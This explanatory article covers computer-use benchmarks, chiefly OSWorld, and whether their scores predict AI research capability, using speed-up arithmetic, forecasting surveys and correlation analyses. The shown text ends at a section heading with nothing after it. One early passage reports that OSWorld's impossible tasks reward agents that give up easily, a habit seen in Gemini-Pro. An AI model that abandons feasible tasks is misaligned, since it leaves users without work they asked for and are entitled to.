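# Computer-use benchmarks and what they say about AI research and development capability

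## How a computer-use agent is tested

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software on a real or virtual computer. For example, to turn a web page into a PDF, it might use a mouse and keyboard to navigate the windows, menus and buttons of a graphical interface, as a person would. It may also type commands into a terminal, a text window for running programs. Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring method. The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its partners released OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, in April 2024.

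Forecasters have treated computer-use scores as evidence of how close AI systems are to doing AI research and development themselves. That work is very different from test tasks such as saving web pages as PDFs, so judging the inference requires some knowledge of how the tests work.

### The agent loop

A computer-use agent consists of a model, usually a large language model that can also read images, and a harness, the software that shows the model the screen, carries out its actions and sets its limits. The harness first sends the model the instruction and an observation of the computer's current state. The model responds with an action, and the harness performs it and sends back a new observation. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches its step limit.

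A screenshot is the obvious observation to give an agent, and the closest to what a person sees. The main alternative is the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen that operating systems produce for screen readers and similar aids. Each entry gives an element's type (such as a button or checkbox), name, state and position. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave models a screenshot, a tree or both. A raw tree usually runs to more than a million tokens, the word fragments that models read, so the harness first removed hidden and inactive elements. About nine in ten observations then fitted into roughly 6,000 tokens. *OSWorld* also tested Set-of-Mark, which draws numbered boxes around the buttons in a screenshot so that the model can name a number instead of estimating coordinates.

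Actions in OSWorld are short pieces of Python code. The line `click(300, 540)` presses the mouse button at a point 300 pixels across and 540 down, and similar lines type text, drag, scroll or press a keyboard shortcut. The agent can also reply WAIT, DONE or FAIL, the last meaning that the task is impossible. One reply may hold several lines of code, or even a loop, so a single step can cover dozens of clicks. This matters when comparing step limits between benchmarks.

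Xie and colleagues describe this setup formally as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the computer is in a state *sₜ*, which includes everything on the disk and in memory. The agent receives only an observation *oₜ* and chooses an action *aₜ*. A transition function maps (*sₜ*, *aₜ*) to the next state *sₜ₊₁*, which yields the next observation. At the end, a reward function returns a number between 0 and 1. Because the state is only partially observable, the agent has to remember or check what it can't see. For example, a screenshot does not show what is inside a minimised window or whether the latest edits have reached the disk. In the 2024 runs the agent had little memory to draw on, because the harness supplied only the three most recent pairs of observation and action.

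### OSWorld in 2024

Every OSWorld task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The tester can restore it to a saved snapshot after each attempt, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder does no damage outside it. Before the agent starts, a configuration file is used to download documents, open programs and arrange windows. The designers wanted tasks to start partway through, because people tend to ask for help with work they have already begun, such as a messy spreadsheet that is open on their screen.

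The collection holds 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with 43 more on Windows for comparison. Most come from forums, tutorials, how-to videos and online courses, and 84 come from earlier benchmarks. The tasks use Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the VLC media player, the image editor GIMP, the code editor VS Code, LibreOffice's programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and basic tools such as the file manager and the terminal. The agent works in one application in 268 tasks and in several in the other 101. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours writing and checking the tasks. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail at set-up. The project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, allows testers to leave them out, so some published scores are based on 361 tasks.

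Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible. They ask for features that the software has dropped or never had, often because a real user thought they existed, and the agent passes only by replying FAIL. The idea is sound, since an assistant that searches endlessly for a missing menu item is useless. But it also rewards agents that give up easily, a habit that Xie and colleagues noticed in Google's Gemini-Pro. Under their rules, an agent that replied FAIL to every task would have scored 8.1%. Only five of the 26 combinations of model and input in their main results scored higher.

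For each task, the designers wrote a checker, a program that checks whether the agent completed it. The checkers use 134 different functions to inspect the final state of the machine. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the checker reads the browser's cookie store and passes the agent if nothing from amazon.com remains. If the task is to address an email without sending it, the checker reads the recipients from the accessibility tree of the open message window. An agent can receive a fractional reward for achieving part of the goal, but the headline figure is essentially the share of tasks completed in full.

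For a human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. The AI agents had 15 steps per task, which should have been enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed the benchmark, cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues in which most tasks needed fewer than ten clicks, text entries or key commands. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-4, completed only 12.24%, using the accessibility tree without a screenshot. The best agent given only screenshots, Gemini-ProV, completed 5.80%.

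The averages hide large differences between kinds of task. The table gives the percentages for the winning agent, for a screenshot-only agent built on GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that reads images), and for the students.

| Kind of task | GPT-4, accessibility tree | GPT-4V, screenshot | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 20.83 | 12.50 | 75.00 |
| Office documents | 3.58 | 1.86 | 71.79 |
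| Browser, email, media player | 25.64 | 7.58 | 70.51 |
| Code editor, image editor | 26.53 | 4.08 | 73.47 |
| Several applications | 2.97 | 6.04 | 73.27 |
| All tasks | 12.24 | 5.26 | 72.36 |

The students did about equally well on every kind of task. The agents had most trouble with office software, where the screen is crowded with small targets, and with tasks that involved more than one program. They also did worse on longer tasks. With Set-of-Mark, GPT-4V completed 16.78% of the tasks that took people less than a minute and 4.59% of those that took more than three. The students' success rate also fell, from 84.91% to 49.57%, but proportionally much less.

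In a sample of 550 failures by GPT-4V agents, Xie and colleagues found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three quarters. The agent had often written a detailed and correct plan in the comments of its code, then clicked in the wrong place. One stray click could open an unrelated window, and the agent could not get back. On 28 tasks that the agents usually handled well, success fell from 50.79% to between 15% and 37% when the researchers moved or shrank the application's window or cluttered the screen with other programs. Low scores in 2024 were largely evidence of inaccurate clicking. Some of the progress since then therefore probably comes from more accurate clicking, which is weak evidence that a model can plan an experiment.

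These results are now out of date. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the best system scored 60.76% on a corrected edition of the test. The lab has since added a harder successor, which has 108 much longer tasks, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The 2024 design still matters because the later versions have kept its loop, virtual machine and inspection of results.

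### One task from start to verdict

The full instruction for one OSWorld task is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Epoch AI reproduces the task's opening state, with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress. The agent's first screenshot shows the current slide in the middle of the window and a column of thumbnails at the side.

In a competent run, the agent might scroll to the bottom of the column, click the second-to-last thumbnail, then hold down Shift and click the last one. It takes a new screenshot to confirm that both are selected. It then opens the menu, chooses the command to duplicate them, checks that two more thumbnails have appeared, and replies DONE. This takes five or six steps if every click hits its target.

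The checker needs a saved copy of a document, so OSWorld runs a short clean-up routine at the end of many tasks. In the examples in OSWorld's documentation, the routine brings a named window to the front, pauses to let the program catch up, and presses Ctrl+S. The harness then copies the file out of the virtual machine. For most office tasks, the checker either compares that file with a reference copy that the designers prepared or looks up particular properties in it. OSWorld's library includes a function for comparing two presentations. In the slide task, an agent would fail such a comparison if it copied the wrong slide, or only one of the two.

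The comparison would check only the final file, not how the agent produced it. The agent could have clicked through the menus or altered the file with a Python script from a terminal, and the result would be the same. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark does not penalise a model for reaching the target state by an unexpected series of actions. The comparison would also miss ten wrong clicks that the agent later undid, or a different file that it deleted on the way, though for an office assistant that deletion might matter more than the slides.

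A task can also have more than one correct result. Suppose the last two slides are A and B. Copying them as a pair gives the order A, B, A, B, while copying them one at a time gives A, A, B, B. Either order satisfies the request, but a checker with a single reference copy would accept only one. OSWorld lets task designers list several acceptable results, any of which earns a pass, but somebody has to think of them in advance. XLANG Lab admits that its team sometimes did not. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The blank line between them could be double-spaced or left alone, but the original marking did not allow for both. The team had also marked a change to VS Code's background as impossible, but models managed it by installing an extension.

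The checker can also require an exact filename and location. In the documentation's worked example, the agent must save a web page as a PDF on the desktop, with the default filename and no margins. The checker looks for a file with that name on the desktop and compares it with a PDF it makes from the same web address. An otherwise correct PDF in the Downloads folder gets no credit, which is fair because the instruction specified the desktop. This method suits tasks whose correct result someone can specify beforehand.

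### What tests of AI research ability ask for

Much of AI research and development, the work of building better AI systems, is not like that. It includes writing code, running and interpreting experiments, and choosing what to try next. Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn more from the same data in a different order. They have to write a program to test the idea and run it at a scale they can afford. If they find that half of the apparent gain comes from a bug, they must then decide whether the other half justifies a run that costs a hundred times as much. The programming is fairly easy to test, because a computer can run the code. The decision about the larger run is harder to test, and the usual tests only partly cover it.

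RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, probably comes closest. It sets open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. The agent receives working code and a measure of quality, such as a program's speed or a model's error, and has a limited time to improve the code's score on that measure. Better solutions earn better scores, with no reference copy to match, so METR can compare the agent's result with those of human experts on the same problem.

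SWE-bench Verified tests code repair. The agent gets a real software project and a description of a fault, changes the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. Most of the tasks are ordinary software maintenance that is not specific to AI. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

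The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results to estimate the agent's probability of success from how long the task takes a person. This probability falls as tasks get longer, and the task length at which it reaches 50% is the model's time horizon.

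A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than a person on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

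The tasks come from RE-Bench, a larger METR collection called HCAST, and a set of short software problems. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR acknowledges that each task is self-contained, with a clear criterion of success, and that the people who supply the times start without background, like a new employee or a freelance contractor. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its suite at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

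Like OSWorld, these tests put an agent in a prepared environment, give it a self-contained task and use a program to score the outcome. But OSWorld's tasks call for a known result in a familiar program, and half of the original ones took a student less than two minutes, while a problem in RE-Bench calls for an improvement that nobody has specified. An OSWorld score is a share of tasks, whereas a time horizon is a length of task. No conversion turns a percentage on OSWorld into hours of research, so any inference from one to the other needs a supporting argument.

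### Two meanings of "predicts"

Two such arguments are in circulation, and people state both by saying that computer-use scores "predict" research capability.

According to the component claim, no AI system can fully automate AI research and development without general computer-use skill, because using a computer is part of the work. One could test this by checking whether any necessary step can be done only through a graphical interface, with no equivalent typed command. If so, an agent that cannot use ordinary software cannot do the entire job. The claim does not imply that computer-use skill is sufficient. A high score on OSWorld would remove one obstacle to automated research, but the score would not show how many others remain.

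The indicator claim is that computer-use scores statistically predict research capability because both reflect the same general ability, so a model that does well on one kind of test will tend to do well on the other. The evidence for this would be many models' scores on both kinds of test. The claim could hold even if researchers never used a mouse, just as a vocabulary test can predict physics marks even if physicists don't need the words.

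Either claim can be true without the other. If an AI company rebuilt all its internal tools to accept typed commands, the component claim would no longer hold there, but the two kinds of score could remain as strongly correlated as before. If a developer trained a model intensively on office software and nothing else, the model's OSWorld score would rise with no gain in research ability. The score would then be a poor indicator, though research would still require the same computer use as before. Showing that some experiments start with a click in a web console therefore supports the component claim but gives no reason to expect the two scores to rise together.

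The 2024 results include a similar, smaller case. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on several common benchmarks, including GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and HumanEval, a test of writing code. On OSWorld, Xie and colleagues found that it scored between 2.84 and 7.76 percentage points below GPT-4V, depending on the input. Its general plans were satisfactory, but it made mistakes such as taking column B of a spreadsheet for column C. This has no bearing on the component claim, and it is only weak evidence against the indicator claim, because it compares two models at a time when every agent scored near the bottom of the scale.

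## The view that computer use is a necessary part of AI research work

Suppose a company is training a language model over several weeks. Each morning a researcher opens a dashboard in a browser and checks the loss curve, a plot of the model's error, for sudden jumps. If a machine has failed, an engineer replaces it through the cloud provider's web console. Somebody explains the delay in the team's chat and updates a planning document. When the model is ready, a tester tries it in the interface that customers will use, to check that tables and images display properly. All of these steps take place in graphical interfaces, so an agent that can't use them leaves the steps to people, however well it writes code. This is the main argument for the component claim.

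By researchers' own accounts, programming is only part of the job. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Running experiments includes watching training runs for faults, which participants described as time-consuming. Analysis includes reading individual examples to work out why a system behaves as it does.

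Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after the US government's database of occupations, gives a longer list. It divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). One of its six categories covers monitoring training runs and keeping large computing clusters and public services running. Epoch AI wants forecasters to use the list to see which parts of the work a rising benchmark score covers. The coding benchmarks leave much of the list uncovered, and a computer-use benchmark might cover some of the rest.

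### How much of the work needs a screen

No published study appears to measure how much time AI researchers spend on work that requires a graphical interface. Owen (2024) called measuring time spent on research tasks a natural next step. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how they divided their time between activities, but it did not have the capacity to analyse those answers in its report. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track researchers' time automatically, using software that still has to be developed.

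Even a good record of how many hours researchers spend on monitoring might not show how many of those hours needed a browser, because a researcher can also read a training log in a terminal. A useful study would have to watch people work and record which steps needed the browser, instead of relying on their estimates. In a METR study from early 2025, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

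### The last skill and the overall speed-up

The missing figure matters because a small share of slow work can hold back an otherwise very fast project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared progress on several kinds of task and found computer use far behind software work. METR said that when and how fast automation happens, in AI research or the wider economy, will probably depend on progress in "the last skills to be automated". It did not predict that computer use would be the last. OSWorld was one of very few tests on which AI systems lagged so badly, and METR could not tell whether such skills would catch up or stagnate.

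A standard formula, known to computer scientists as Amdahl's law, makes the argument exact. Let *f₁*, *f₂* and so on be the shares of a project's time that each activity took before AI, adding up to 1. Let *s₁*, *s₂* and so on be the number of times faster that AI makes each activity. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*f₁*/*s₁* + *f₂*/*s₂* + … + *fₙ*/*sₙ*)

For example, suppose a 100-hour project consists of 90 hours of coding and 10 hours of screen work. These shares and all the others below are invented. If AI makes the coding 20 times faster but the screen work still takes 10 hours, the coding takes 4.5 hours and the whole project takes 14.5, an overall speed-up of 6.9 times. Even if the coding took no time, the 10 hours of screen work would limit the speed-up to 10 times. If only two hours stay unchanged and the other 98 become 20 times faster, those 98 hours shrink to 4.9 and the overall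 speed-up is 14.5 times.

| Share of time unchanged (invented) | Overall speed-up if the rest becomes 20 times faster | Ceiling, however fast the rest becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 2% | 14.5 | 50 |
| None | 20 | No ceiling |

The formula also shows where the next improvement would help most. In the first case, doubling the speed of coding again, to 40 times, raises the overall speed-up from 6.9 to 8.2, while doubling the speed of the screen work raises it to 10.5. Once coding is fast, a modest gain in a lagging skill can raise the overall speed-up more than another large gain in coding, which is probably the best reason for a forecaster to watch OSWorld.

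The same arithmetic limits the claim. A company that could do all but 2% of its research work 20 times faster would not have fully automated research, but it would still be moving 14.5 times as fast as before. The component claim concerns full automation, and research could accelerate suddenly before reaching that point.

The shares in the formula must also be shares of elapsed time, which can differ greatly from hours of labour. METR (2026) gives an example in a note on its own future projects. An agent may write code in minutes, but short experiments take hours, and peer review, collecting data from people and training runs take days or weeks. A future research paper might take six weeks from start to finish and include perhaps eight hours of agent work, excluding the time evaluations take to run.

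In one way this strengthens the case for computer use. If a training run stops at midnight and only a person can restart it from the web console, the run may sit idle for eight hours waiting for a two-minute task. But most of the delays that METR lists are unrelated to computer use. The training itself would take just as long even if the agent supervising it used every program perfectly. Computer use may therefore be one of several bottlenecks, and others may cause longer delays.

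AI can also speed up research work more than it increases the work's value. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One likely reason is that people take on extra tasks because AI has made them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. The 6.9 in the example above is a speedup on a fixed list of tasks, so it probably overstates the gain in useful research.

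### OSWorld in the AI Digest surveys

In 2024, some forecasters were already treating OSWorld as a sign of progress towards automated research. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents predicted the best score that any AI system would achieve by the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research and development. Every question was optional, and 352 of the 421 respondents answered the one on OSWorld.

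Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on the social network X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were therefore far from representative and, if anything, likely to expect fast progress. The table gives the best score when the survey opened, the median forecast and the outcome.

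| Benchmark | What it tests | At the start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

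On RE-Bench, a score of 0 represents the quality of the code the agent receives, and 1 represents that of an expert's reference solution. The result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, with reported scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath, so later respondents started from higher figures.

For OSWorld, Epoch AI first published an outcome of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The forecasters had underestimated progress, though by less than on Cybench. The more cautious ones thought the tasks depended on interpreting images, a weakness of language models at the time, while the bolder ones expected time and effort to solve what they saw as ordinary engineering problems.

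The organisers, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), say in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they listed the test because they see competent computer use as a step towards "drop-in remote workers", meaning AI systems that could take over a remote employee's job using the same software. This is a version of the component claim for office work in general. For AI research, Epoch AI considered RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench clearly relevant because they involve a lot of coding, but called OSWorld and FrontierMath "more debatable". It still thought computer use was probably quite important for AI research.

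That seems a fair description of OSWorld's position. The survey's organisers assumed that computer use mattered to research but didn't test this. They asked respondents how high the score would go, but not what a score of 60% would allow a research team to do. Epoch AI warns that even success on RE-Bench does not imply that AI can automate research, because the benchmark's tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and rarely require work on several things at once. The warning applies even more to OSWorld, whose tasks aren't research.

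The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with entries open until 25 January (AI Futures Project, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). They seem to have dropped OSWorld, which was already a year old when the AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. According to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), none of the benchmarks in its current survey except the time horizon existed when it wrote that scenario. A likely reason is that the best AI system had matched the students' completion rate by the end of 2025, which left much less to forecast.

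### OSWorld in AI 2027

AI 2027 describes, stage by stage, how AI companies might automate coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It forecast that the best agents would score 65% on OSWorld in mid-2025, compared with 38% for Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent at the time, and 70% for a skilled non-expert.

AI 2027 makes this forecast in a footnote to a passage about agents that companies advertise as personal assistants, which can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet. The scenario treats coding and research agents separately. Its date for "superhuman coders", the stage before automated research, came from extending METR's time horizon, as Epoch AI explains in its post on research tasks. Citing AI 2027 as evidence that OSWorld scores predict automated research therefore misreads the scenario, which used METR's measure for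 that purpose.

The AI Futures Project graded its 2025 predictions early in 2026. It estimated that overall quantitative progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Its OSWorld forecast was also 65%, but that is a coincidence. The project put the grades for individual predictions in a spreadsheet and did not discuss OSWorld in its post. The coding benchmark it discussed was SWE-bench Verified, where it had forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best actual score was 74.5%.

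Outside readers had already checked the OSWorld forecast and disagreed about how well it held up. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) points out that the mid-2025 chapter contained only two concrete numerical predictions, for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, and concludes that agents were late. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) is more favourable and judges the forecast late by weeks, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% at the end of September and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 70% on 3 October.

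A commenter on that post objected that these scores came from OSWorld-Verified, the corrected edition, while the forecast referred to the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 28% on the original and about 36% on the corrected edition. The commenter estimated that the best score on the original was nearer 56%. The author replied that Operator's score had fallen from 38% to 31%, so the new edition was not clearly easier. If the two editions are roughly comparable, the forecast was a few points above the best score XLANG Lab reported for July and correct by early October, which is good for a forecast of a 27-point rise in a few months.

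The AI Futures Project found that by the end of 2025 AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of AI research. It also judged that AI was speeding up research by less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. Technical staff at Anthropic had reported a median doubling of their coding productivity, but the AI Futures Project inferred a much smaller gain for research as a whole because limited computing power holds it back. The speed-up formula applies here too, with computing power instead of screen work as the part that stays slow. None of this contradicts the component claim, but a nearly correct forecast of OSWorld scores was of very little use in predicting how fast research would go.

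### When every model has the skill

A test of a necessary skill can also stop being informative once everyone passes it. Airlines require pilots to see well, but when every applicant has passed the eye test, the results can't be used to predict who will be best at landing in a crosswind. Similarly, if all the leading models can operate ordinary software, small differences between their OSWorld scores will be weak evidence of which of them can do research, even if research requires that skill.

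In the invented 100-hour project, each further speed-up of the screen work helps less. With coding 20 times faster, making the 10 hours of screen work 10 times faster raises the overall speed-up from 6.9 to 18.2, but doubling the speed of the screen work after that raises it only to 20. If the component claim is true, a computer-use score should matter most while agents are bad at the task, and progressively less as they improve. A rise from 25% to 70% may remove a serious obstacle, but a rise from 90% to 95% would probably change little unless the remaining failures involved something important.

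That date may not have arrived by the end of 2025, even though the best OSWorld score matched the students'. The best system scored 72.6%, so it still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Suppose, generously, that an agent finished 72.6% of the project's screen work instantly and a person did the rest. About 2.7 hours of work would remain, and the overall speed-up would be about 14 times. Someone would also have to find out which tasks had failed, which could take longer than doing them. Owen noted that monitoring training runs may require high reliability, so a person might still have to watch them. OSWorld's tasks were also short, while research may need an agent to work on screen for hours without a serious mistake.

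Computer use also probably won't be the last skill to arrive. Owen's participants identified the obstacles as reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. They were only eight people, speaking in 2024, and people may not think to mention using a mouse as a skill. But Chan and colleagues have similar priorities in more recent work. They list SWE-bench, RE-Bench and two other benchmarks as current tests of AI research ability, but not OSWorld. The gaps they most want to fill include generating and choosing research ideas, and research on safety and security.

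Some of the screen work may disappear. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings, as human researchers do, if they can communicate with each other in other ways. The same could be true of the chat messages and planning documents in the example at the start. A company might also replace some of its dashboards and web consoles with code.

The claim is strongest for research on computer use itself. A team that trains computer-use agents has to check that each practice task can be done on screen, and then work out why an agent failed it. To trace failures to misplaced clicks, Xie and colleagues needed to know where the button was as well as the coordinates of the click.

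## The view that one general ability drives both kinds of score

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. For example, a model that can answer graduate-level science questions is probably also good at repairing code. This pattern is the main support for the indicator claim, which holds that one general ability drives both computer-use and research scores. Most of the data on the pattern comes from Epoch AI.

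### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared the order in which different benchmarks rank the same models. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, because progress on a benchmark is rarely a straight line and slows down near the top. For *n* models, with *d* as the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

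ρ is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on a coding test, and the same models come 2nd, 3rd, 1st, 4th and 5th on a computer-use test. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 6, and ρ is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

That invented pair is close to the real average. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories. (In its methods note, Epoch AI reverses these two figures and counts 15 benchmarks. The main text probably has the order right, since it describes agreement across categories as nearly as high as agreement within them.) A maths test therefore ranks models much as a coding test does, as one would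 expect if general ability mattered more than the subject.

*PACE* (2026) applies the same premise. It proposes predicting the results of agent tests, which are expensive to run, from cheaper question-and-answer tests, because both require abilities such as planning, writing code and checking the result.

None of the four categories in Epoch AI's figures is computer use, so 0.68 does not estimate how well OSWorld agrees with a coding test. Some pairs of benchmarks may also share as few as five models. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, 14 of which give a correlation of 0.7 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree that well by chance about 12% of the time. The median of many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair.

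### The effect of release dates

A larger problem is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI's example is METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two models in the same order, so almost any test covering such a long period will correlate with the time horizons.

A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Let a model's coding score be *t* + *c* and its computer-use score be *t* + *u*. Here *t* is a trend that depends only on the release date, and *c* and *u* are separate skills with no connection to each other or to the date. If each skill has a variance of 1, the correlation between the two scores is:

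*r* = Var(*t*) / (Var(*t*) + 1)

If the trend has a variance of 4, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. Among models of similar date, the trend's variance might be only 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, though the two skills are just as unrelated as before. With steady progress, the trend's variance grows with the square of the period, so the first case covers a period four times as long as the second, such as four years instead of one.

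A shared trend can help predict whether next year's models will be better at both kinds of work, as long as the trend continues. But for comparing two models released in the same month, the correlation of 0.2 is the relevant one, and a lead on OSWorld would be very weak evidence that a model is also better at AI research and development.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the trend from the scores of 19 models on five well-known tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and short programs. For each test he fitted a straight line through the scores over time, then compared how far each model was above or below the line. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten pairs remained positively correlated. Release dates therefore seem to explain some of the agreement but far from all of it. None of the tests involved computer use, so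 OSWorld scores may still depend more heavily on release date.

Models released at the same time also differ in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in them appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Larger models tend to do better on every test. Size would then roughly predict both computer use and research ability, but training a given model to use a computer would not necessarily make it better at research.

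### One scale for 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index builds the idea of a general ability into a single number. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and can compare models that have never taken the same test. Epoch AI likens the method to chess ratings. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve converts these into an expected score. A standard curve of this kind is:

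expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model two units more capable should score 88%, and one two units less capable should score 12%. If an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling one and a new one have both taken a hard test, the index can estimate how far apart the old and new models are, because the middling model links the two tests. The index can therefore still compare models after its older benchmarks become too easy for new ones.

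Epoch AI has suggested using the index to detect automated research after it begins. If AI systems took over AI research and made it faster, capability scores should rise more steeply. In simulated data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

However, the index is partly circular as evidence for a single ability, because it assumes that one number is enough. The real test is how well that number reproduces a model's scores on individual benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it does so very well. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90, though one benchmark's correlation is only 0.46, and each benchmark is also an input to the index.

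### General capability and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis can show whether the scores contain anything besides general ability. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then the sum that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on until no variation remains. Suppose two tests have the same spread of scores and a correlation of 0.8. The first sum is their average, which captures 90% of the variation. The difference between the two scores captures the other 10% and shows which models are better at one test than at the other.

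Epoch AI applied this method to the data behind its index, which included OSWorld. One general component captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, and the largest was 0.30, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. SWE-bench Verified, a test of code repair, had a weight of 0.23. OSWorld was not among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights, so it probably reflects general ability less closely than SWE-bench Verified does.

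Epoch AI then compared the remaining components with those in random data of the same shape. All but one looked like noise, and that one was borderline. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Tasks on a desktop computer | 0.35 |
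| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model has a high value on this component if it does better at agent tasks than at vision and very hard mathematics, after allowing for its general ability. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness".

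This suggests that something besides general ability affects computer-use scores. It is apparently not better vision, because the two vision tests have negative weights. But the evidence is weak. The component barely stood out from noise, and many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models, which could have exaggerated existing patterns. Anthropic's models also dominate the top of the list, so the component may reflect the company's training priorities instead of a distinct skill. The component is not specific to screens either, because the Factorio test is in the same group. If it reflects persistence in long tasks, and AI research also needs persistence, that would support the indicator claim.

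The general component may also be shrinking. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four older tests among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024. The later group contained only four models, too few to confirm a decline, though a decline would make sense if companies had begun to specialise.

### Four abilities instead of one

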